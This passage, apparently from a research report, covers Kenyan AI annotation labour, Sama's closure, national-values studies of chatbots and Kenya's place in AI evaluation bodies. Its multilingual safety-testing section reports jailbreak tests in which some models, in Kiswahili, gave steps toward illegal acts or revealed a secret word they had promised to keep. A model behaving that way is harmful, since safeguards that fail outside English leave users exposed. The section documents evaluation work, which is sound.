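After 2023, Sama stopped moderating Facebook but kept doing annotation for Meta. In early 2026, news reports alleged that its workers had to review private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms or having sex. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) says Meta paused its work with Sama in March because of the allegations and then ended the contract.

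On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, more than four times as many as in 2023. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep its Meta contract, and that most of those affected worked on the Meta programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks reports that they had six days' notice. Kenyan law normally requires a month, so the six days may be the notice before work stopped rather than before pay ended.

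The workers who described the footage drew attention to a real privacy problem, since owners of the glasses probably did not expect strangers in Nairobi to watch them. But the workers could not make Meta both change how it handled the footage and keep the work in Nairobi. If the reports did cause Meta to leave, then these annotators and many of their colleagues lost their jobs because some of them spoke out. An annotator at another firm might reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

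HapaKenya (2026) suggests another reason for the exit, noting that it came during the long court battle and growing regulatory pressure. This is possible, but Meta kept giving Sama annotation work for three years after the moderators sued. The reports about the glasses are a more likely trigger because they came only weeks before the pause.

### Why Sama closed

In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets. It blamed lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The timing fits the loss of Meta as a client better. Sama had survived more than four years of Motaung's case and more than three years of the larger case, but it lasted less than seven months after the redundancies. No Kenyan court had ordered it to pay the moderators damages.

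Lawsuits can still harm a company before a court rules. Sama had to pay lawyers, and a possible bill of $70 million or more would worry any lender or buyer. New clients may also have avoided Sama because court reports named its clients too. When it lost the Meta contract, Sama said it would continue with annotation and the evaluation of AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The lawsuits may explain why it could not find enough of this work to survive, but so could an unrelated fall in demand for routine annotation.

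The most plausible explanation is that losing Meta's business caused Sama's immediate crisis and the lawsuits made recovery harder. Sama's financial records could show how much it spent on each case and how much revenue Meta had provided. Without them, Sama's own explanation deserves some caution, because a failing company has reason to blame people who sued it. The moderators' supporters also have reason to put all the blame on Meta.

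The closure makes Meta's liability much more important to the moderators. If they win only against Sama, they will have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left. If a court found that Meta was also their employer, they would have a defendant that can pay.

### New claims in Kenya and a notice in France

Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 other former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 120 million shillings each (about $930,000), more than twice the fixed sums in the 2023 case. One of them, whom the court papers identify only as MAE, accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not obey.

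In November, more than 100 former workers were demanding that the companies answer for exploitative conditions, Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. The same month, Ngugi (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* as a question of who is accountable when people who keep a platform safe say the work has made them ill.

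In September 2026 the CGT, one of France's largest union federations, sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, which had bought Majorel in 2023. Such a notice is normally the first step in enforcing France's 2017 duty of vigilance law. The law requires large French companies to identify and prevent serious harm to people working for their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors, including those abroad. A company that receives a notice has three months to comply. After that, the union can ask a French court to order the company to comply, with a daily fine if it refuses.

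This route avoids the dispute over jurisdiction that took up two years of the Kenyan cases, because a French court can clearly try a French company. But the law covers Teleperformance and not Meta, which sets the moderation rules and targets. It would not have helped against Sama, which had its headquarters in the United States, where there is no comparable federal law. The union in Paris also decides how far to take the case, so workers in Nairobi would depend on an ally with its own priorities.

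### The government and the outsourcing bills

The moderators named the attorney general and the labour and health ministries as interested parties in their case, which gave the Kenyan government an early chance to help clarify the law. By June 2023 none of the three had appeared in court, and neither had COTU. Ongaya ordered them to review whether Kenya's safety and employment laws protect digital workers, and to report back.

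The government's main response was the 2024 bill to shield outsourcing firms' clients from lawsuits. Under Nderi's ruling, a client can be liable if it controls the work, whatever the contract says, but the bill would make liability depend on whose name is on the contract. A new law would normally not apply to earlier events, so the existing cases could continue, but an annotator hired afterwards could probably sue only the outsourcing firm.

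Sama's closure shows the risk if annotators can sue only the outsourcing firm. Such a firm may own little except leases and computers, and it may close when its main client leaves. An annotator who won her case might then have nobody to collect from.

Supporters of the bill can also point to Sama, which employed more than a thousand people and blames lawsuits for its departure. Clients that fear unlimited claims may choose another country. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the desire for outsourcing jobs has led the government to effectively side with Meta. Her article concerns a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war.

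A law could also divide the risk. South Africa makes a client and a temporary employment agency jointly liable for some breaches of labour law. After three months, it also treats many low-paid agency workers as the client's employees. An outsourcing firm that supervises its own staff may fall outside these rules. Kenya could write a similar rule for outsourcing and limit the client's share to unpaid wages and medical care. Clients would then know roughly how much they might owe, and workers would have some protection if the outsourcing firm closed.

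### Moderation moves to Ghana

Meta also moved some of its moderation out of Kenya. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 people were moderating for Meta at a site run by Majorel in Accra, Ghana. Workers described depression, insomnia and drug use, and lawyers were preparing claims on their behalf. Base pay was reportedly far below what Sama had paid in Nairobi, though bonuses could raise it considerably. Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, defended its pay and said it provided psychological support.

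Meta's move to Ghana is the best evidence for the government's claim that employers leave when workers sue. The evidence is not conclusive, because lower pay would have attracted Meta to Ghana anyway, and a client that has just changed contractors can move cheaply since it must train new people wherever they are. Even so, Kenyan moderators now have to assume that Meta can do without them, which was less obvious in 2019.

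Within a couple of years, the work had moved to Ghana and moderators there were making the same complaints. If moderators sue wherever the work goes, a client gains less by moving, which gives unions one reason to cooperate across borders. In April 2025, unions from Kenya, Ghana, the Philippines and several other countries formed an alliance of content moderators at a meeting in Nairobi. Any one government could still undercut the alliance by offering clients weaker rules. But the unions can cooperate without agreeing on a wage, for example by sharing evidence about the same employer or asking for the same psychological care.

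### The ILO's convention on platform work

An international minimum standard could make it harder for governments to compete in this way. On 12 June 2026 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention 193 on work through digital platforms. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The convention covers people who get work through a digital labour platform, online or in person, even if the platform calls them independent contractors. An annotator who finds tasks on a site like Remotasks is covered. A Sama employee probably would not be, because an ordinary outsourcing firm that hires office staff is not a platform, even if the client sends them tasks through its own software. Motaung and most of the other moderators who sued would have gained little from the convention.

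| Worker | Covered by Convention 193? | Main obstacle to better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator on an online platform | Yes, in countries that ratify | The platform may be abroad and can close accounts |
| Annotator employed by an outsourcing firm | Probably not | The client can end the contract |
| Moderator employed by an outsourcing firm | Probably not | The client denies being the employer |

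Countries that ratify the convention must protect platform workers' health and safety and their right to organize and bargain collectively. They must ensure that platforms pay workers in full and on time, and tell them how automated systems affect their work. If a platform suspends or closes a worker's account, the worker must be able to have a human review the decision. Such a review would matter a great deal to annotators, who can lose their income overnight when software flags their account. The convention does not set a minimum rate per task, so better pay would still depend on national law or bargaining.

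An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified this one by early December 2026, so it cannot take effect before the end of 2027. Kenya and other members must normally bring it before their parliaments within a year of adoption, or 18 months in exceptional cases, but they do not have to ratify it.

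If Kenya ratifies, it will still have to enforce the rules against platforms based abroad. A platform could argue, as Meta did, that it has no office in Nairobi and employs nobody there. The 2024 judgment would help an annotator answer that argument, because a platform could not expect a Kenyan court to dismiss her claim before hearing the evidence. She would also need enough money to wait for a trial, and the moderators have been waiting since 2022.

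## Experiments on whose values AI models express

The Kenyan unions and lawsuits have been about pay, health and dismissals, not about how AI models should behave. Annotators affect that behaviour, but how much the model reflects their opinions depends on the developer's choices.

### From an annotator's choice to a chatbot's answer

Preference data consists of the choices annotators make between answers under a developer's guidelines. The developer usually applies it in two steps. It first trains a reward model, a program that tends to give higher scores to the answers annotators preferred. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

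Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of answers x and y, then

P(annotator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

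Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice after a death in the family. Answer x is secular, and answer y offers comfort from the person's faith. One group of annotators supplies 80 percent of the labels and prefers x 90 percent of the time. A second group supplies the other 20 percent and prefers x 20 percent of the time. Together they choose x in 76 percent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the fitted score for x is higher than the score for y by ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15.

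The chatbot may then favour x even more than the annotators did. In the standard method, training multiplies the odds of x over y by e^(difference/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the chatbot gave both answers equally often before training, it gives x about 91 percent of the time afterwards. Everyone uses the same chatbot, so people who think like the second group mostly get the answer they like less.

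| What happens | Combined preference for x | Score difference | Chatbot gives x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups label honestly | 76% | 1.15 | 91% |
| The second group withdraws | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |
| The second group always chooses y | 72% | 0.94 | 87% |
| The developer gives both groups equal weight | 55% | 0.20 | 60% |

Withholding labels can therefore reduce a group's influence. A strike over pay works if the client needs the labels. But if the client can manage with only the first group's labels, the second group's strike just makes the chatbot more secular. The second group would have to supply more than 57 percent of the labels to make the chatbot favour y through honest labelling.

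Exaggeration helps the second group a little, as the third row shows. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models annotators who misreport their preferences in this way to steer an AI system. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), annotators have no incentive to lie if each would always give the same answer to the same comparison, because there is then no degree of preference to exaggerate. A client that compares annotators' answers might also notice a group that always chose the religious answer.

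Equal weighting would help the second group far more, but only the developer can introduce it. The developer may not know that there are two groups, because the same 76 percent could come from annotators who all mildly prefer x. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers cannot reveal such groups, and that annotators would have to rank three or more answers. A developer can also look for groups by recording who gave each label.

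Many annotators are paid to apply someone else's preferences, although the example assumes they express their own. If a client's guidelines tell annotators to prefer secular advice, a devout annotator in Nairobi who wants to keep her job will choose the secular response, x, and her labels will express the client's values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, not as ground truth. The number of Kenyans who label data is therefore a poor measure of Kenya's influence on a model.

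### Comparing models with national surveys

Outsiders can rarely see a developer's labels, so researchers compare finished models' answers with opinion surveys. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers in each country. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and other Western countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that later studies have often repeated this result. When Durmus's team asked the model how someone from another country would respond, its answers shifted, but it sometimes justified them with stereotypes.

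*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

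Newer models follow a similar pattern. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. They compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Kenya, Egypt, India and Mexico, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

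GPT-5.4's answers were about 0.34 away from the national results on average. Asking in the local language did not reduce this gap, and telling the model where the user lived reduced it by only 0.007. Asking it to predict how a person from the country would answer reduced the gap by 0.073. GPT-5.4 can thus partly predict what Egyptians or Kenyans think, but its own answers barely move toward their views when it is told that the user is one of them. Gemini and Qwen also came closest to the national results when asked to predict. Claude's gap fell by about 0.02 whichever way the prompt mentioned the country.

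These gaps overstate the mismatch, because the model gives one answer while people give different ones. If 60 percent of Kenyans agree with a statement, a model that agrees with it is still 0.4 away from them. The Kenyan comparison also includes only people who took the survey in English.

AI models' values may be unlike those of any country, so "Western" may not be quite the right word for them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. More than half of the 21 models they examined in detail also varied less in their answers than the people of any country. A chatbot could therefore be closer to Americans than to Kenyans and still be unlike either. Some of the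 distance between models and people may come from the method, since the models responded to specially designed scenarios and the people answered a survey.

### How reliable these measurements are

Small changes in a questionnaire can change which country's views a model appears to share. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects what a question means, but the answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

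Khan and colleagues also found that a model's resemblance to a country on some issues was a poor predictor of its resemblance on others. An earlier study had made models choose, for example, between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold up when Khan and colleagues gave a model the option of indifference.

Language adds to the uncertainty. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, and that the direction of the shift varies by topic. The neutral positions in two languages may be far apart on one topic but close together, or in reverse order, on another.

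*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the World Values Survey's main value scales do not support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies, which leaves out most of the Global South. Many different methods support the general finding that models are not neutral between cultures, but changing the order of the answer options may change a ranking of countries by their similarity to a model. A government that wants to complain about a model should therefore test it with several question formats and with ordinary requests for advice.

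### Who writes the options

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by studying everyday chatbot answers. The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed traditional or secular values, or that stressed security or self-expression. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

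This uniformity also limits what annotators can teach a model, because they can choose only among the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of sets included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one stressing security. In the earlier example, if both answers to the bereaved user were secular, religious annotators could not teach the chatbot to mention faith even if they supplied every label.

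The usual method also limits PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 to capture preferences from around the world. Its participants came from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 40 percent were from the United States and Britain. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and answers to train models to favour a particular value. The trained models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, about what chance would produce.

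The researchers solved this by asking a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share containing an answer that stressed security rose to 53 percent. Models fine-tuned on these answers beat the original models about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Meta's team then used this method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment.

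| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |

Community Alignment, a public dataset, has much more data in Hindi and Portuguese, but none of its annotators are from Africa. Meta paid the annotators $28 to $90 an hour, many times what Sama's workers earned. Meta also chose the countries and the method, so Indians and Brazilians gained some influence over the dataset but no control over which models use it.

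### Training a model on one country's values

A developer can also adapt a model to a country without hiring annotators there. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues built PLURAL from the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries. They used AI models to turn these answers into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that did not.

They then trained separate copies of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and compared them with a different study of national cultures. The average error fell by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3 percent.

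In a blind test, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which model's answers were more typical of their country's values. They chose the retrained model 66 percent of the time overall. The share was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically different from chance. The test used prompts on which the two models differed most, so users would probably notice less of a difference in ordinary conversation. The researchers could not find enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

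The five national copies still resembled one another far more than the countries do, keeping only about 18 percent of the variation between countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Bolivia, and asked them to answer as people from each. Training raised the models' agreement with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also shrank the differences between answers from different countries. A measure of those differences fell from between 17 and 32 to below 11, compared with 37.9 for real respondents.

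The trained models had mostly learned to give the most popular answer. When asked how often people attend religious services, the models overwhelmingly chose an option that 39 percent of respondents had picked. A model can therefore get a better cultural score while representing minorities worse.

PLURAL matters for bargaining because its survey data are public. A developer can use them to make a chatbot somewhat more Indian without an agreement with Indian workers or the Indian government.

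### National models

Governments and companies in several countries have built their own models, partly to reflect local culture. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones, including GPT-4o. On a map of values based on the World Values Survey, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was.

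The researchers also tested the models on 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. None of the models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, leaned towards American opinion by 22 percent of the maximum possible. In India, 53 percent of respondents said military rule would be a good way to govern, and 17 percent said it would be "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, compared with the 63 percent of Americans who chose it.

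Most of these Indian models were built on foreign ones. Sarvam-M is based on a model by the French company Mistral, and others are based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Further training on Indian languages did not reliably add knowledge of Indian customs. Gajendra answered 45 percent of questions about Indian culture correctly, compared with 57 percent for the Llama model it was built on. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* identifies the original training text as a major source of cultural mismatch, which would explain why later training has limited effect.

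The pattern also appeared in practical use. The researchers asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking for leave. Most of them received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or described Indian life as exotic. These were fairly small models, and a larger one trained from scratch on Indian material might do better. But owning a model, or the chips that run it, does not by itself give a country a model with its people's values.

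### Public input into a model's principles

Developers can also ask the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles and found it as capable as one trained on the company's, and less biased in tests covering nine social categories.

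In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to judge how its models should behave. It then changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants from them.

In both cases the company chose the participants and the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The participants were consulted but could not bargain, because they had nothing to withhold. Consultation can still give people more influence than labelling does, because one change to a written principle can affect millions of labels. The Kenyan annotator who has to prefer secular advice, for example, would gain more from a new guideline than from a hundred colleagues who share the same views.

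### Safety tests in ten languages

People who disagree about religion or politics may still agree that a chatbot should not help someone commit fraud. But a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this by the International Network, whose members include Kenya's AI safety institute. The Network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi.

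Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). An AI model judged each response, and people who knew the language checked the judgements. On average, the human reviewers rated 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent.

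In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably, a worse result than the averages suggest. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would learn little from their English scores. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

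Kenya's own analysis describes how the Kiswahili safeguards failed. A model might give some of the steps for an illegal act before saying the act was illegal. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Other responses switched to English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

The AI judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognize a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Kiswahili was not among the six, but a low rate of disagreement can hide errors of tone. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge and a Kiswahili speaker agreed 95 percent of the time. In one exception, which involved young people, the judge treated "they're still learning" and the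 Kiswahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar, while the speaker found the Kiswahili much harsher.

What counts as harm can vary by country. Canada's institute, which tested Cantonese, noted that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. They warn that most results come from a single run with few annotators, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

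*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in this exercise "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the Kiswahili section, and there is no record that it had direct access to the models. The label seems harsh, since Kenyan staff are named as co-authors and anyone with suitable hardware could have downloaded both models. But unlike Japan and Australia, Kenya ran no tests of its own, so it depended on others for both the results and the list of harms.

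Kenya also contributed a Kiswahili section to a later joint test of models acting as agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Some simulated users were openly malicious, and others gave ambiguous instructions or made ordinary requests that could cause harm if the agent was careless. The Network's members now agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. This agreement gives Kenya's institute a reason to keep asking for Kiswahili tests, but it does not oblige developers to fix the problems those tests reveal.

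### Who may speak for a population

A model that matched a country's average values would still be a poor match for many of its people. People's values can be traditional or secular, and can emphasize security or self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found substantial numbers of people with each of the four combinations in all five countries they surveyed. For example, most Kenyans are Christian, so a Kenyan chatbot that always offered Christian comfort after a death would please the majority but fail Muslims on the coast.

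Elected governments have some claim to decide whose values AI models express. They already decide what schools teach and which speech is illegal, and nobody else in the country has a comparable mandate. If they don't decide, a foreign company will. A government can also bargain for a whole population, while a single user can only stop using the product.

Governments care how chatbots describe them. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A week later the government told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable AI models in India. It dropped the requirement within a month, after start-ups objected. China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values." If a developer accepted every such demand, its model might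 reflect the views of whoever holds office rather than those of the population.

Surveys are an alternative, but their results can conflict with the rights of the people surveyed. A chatbot that followed Indian survey answers on military rule would recommend something incompatible with India's constitution, which the elected government would be unlikely to want. PLURAL includes training examples in which men have more right to a job than women, because some respondents said so. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues found that their national models' answers on gender equality barely changed, perhaps because of the original model's safety training. They leave open whether a closer match would be fair representation or harmful bias. Women in a country where most people think men have more right to a job might prefer the foreign default.

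Annotators cannot speak for a country either. Few of the young, educated applicants in the Sama trial would claim to represent farmers or pensioners. Their union has a mandate to negotiate working conditions, but not to decide what a chatbot should tell Kenyans about religion. It could reasonably ask to see the guidelines and to report any that make no sense locally.

A government's claim is strongest where a public fact or valid law applies, such as which medicines are legal or how to register to vote. On contested moral questions, a model could describe the main views in the country or follow the individual user's stated wishes. A government could also bargain for better testing without claiming to know what its people believe. For example, Kenya could refuse to buy a chatbot for its clinics until the developer published Kiswahili safety results and let an independent Kenyan body check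 them.

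## Seats and votes in AI safety institutes, United Nations bodies and summits

A Kenyan body that checked chatbots before the government bought them would need staff, computers and access to the models. Kenya already has an AI safety institute, and it belongs to the main international group of such institutes. Like most Global South governments, it also takes part in United Nations (UN) talks on AI. Proving that a government had influence in these forums is harder than proving that it was present, because it requires evidence that a text, a budget or a decision would have been different without that government.

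### The International Network and its powers

The International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

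Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. The Network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the European Union agreed to in Seoul in May 2024, which Kenya had not signed. The US government organized the San Francisco meeting and had welcomed President Ruto on a state visit six months earlier. Kenya may therefore owe its seat more to good relations with Washington than to anything it could have withheld.

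In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names, and the group now concentrates on how to test models well. The US institute also has political aims in the group. It wants technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

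Members compare methods, publish advice and run tests together, but membership gives them no power to make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. For that, a government needs its own law or the developer's consent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them for testing models before release. These agreements are between the US government and the companies, and give Kenya no rights.

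The Network finished its first guide to best practice in 2026 and presented it in Seoul. The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published papers to go with the guide. It does not name Kenya's institute as an author.

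### Kenya inside, India and Brazil outside

Kenya does not appear to have published its institute's budget or staff numbers. The UK's institute has had about £66 million a year. The joint test reports each credit about four authors from Kenya and 12 from Singapore, which gives a rough idea of how members differ in size. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no public record of computers set aside for its tests. It also cannot easily turn to local research money, because most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, 2026).

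India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's first meeting. The institute is a group of universities and research bodies coordinated by the government's IndiaAI Mission, and it has no power to regulate. The late start does not fully explain why India is still outside the Network, since Australia was a founding member and announced an institute only in November 2025. Brazil does not appear to have an equivalent body. Neither the Network nor either government seems to have said publicly whether India or Brazil asked to join.

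Members of the Network have tested models in Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member and no Indian institute took part. They planned to continue their discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026.

### Who ran the joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, examines what an evaluator needs to work independently. It distinguishes two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide which harms to test for and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test depends on. The paper then considers how long the evaluator can use these resources, whether the test is good enough for the place where its results are meant to be used, and whether the evaluator could publish and repeat it without anyone's permission.

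The researchers applied these questions to the Network's three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025, and recorded each member's role in each test. The table shows each member's results as a count out of the tests in which it had a recorded role. A member counted as helping to design a test if it led the test or added something new, such as tasks or measures.

| Member | Ran models | Helped design | Led |
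|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| European Union | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Kenya's role grew after the second test, in which it only analysed Kiswahili answers. For the third, on AI agents, it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks from its own region into the exercise. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and scored them with its own tools. The AI models used for scoring disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of results, depending on the model. Disagreement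 was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which was Kenya's main area of expertise.

Like Kenya, Canada has no recorded model runs, even though it is rich and has many AI researchers. This makes it less likely that poverty alone explains Kenya's position. Both countries may have agreed to specialize in languages and analysis. The published reports may also leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

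The same researchers examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that African teams which designed a test but relied on someone else's computers had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The individual cases are more informative. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, controlled the whole of its study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, which used only about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a Spanish study, but all the analysis took place in Spain. That study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so more chips would not have moved the analysis to Africa.

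### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

Global South governments have a majority in the UN, but not in the Network. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, can win a vote in the General Assembly if its members stay united. But Assembly resolutions do not bind AI developers and seldom bind governments.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports each year on what researchers know about AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

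The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." According to the UN, 117 countries voted for the appointments. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so the result shows wide support but not a united Global South.

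The UN chose the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Its members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and no more than two may have the same nationality. One co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines, and the other, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is Canadian. At least three members lead African research centres, in Burkina Faso, Uganda and South Africa, according to AI4D (2026), a network of African AI laboratories.

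The members' regions are a weak guide to whose interests they will promote, because they serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. Some also have ties to more than one region. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, founded a centre in Burkina Faso and is a professor in Luxembourg. He has said he will press for assessments that cover developing countries' safety problems and languages.

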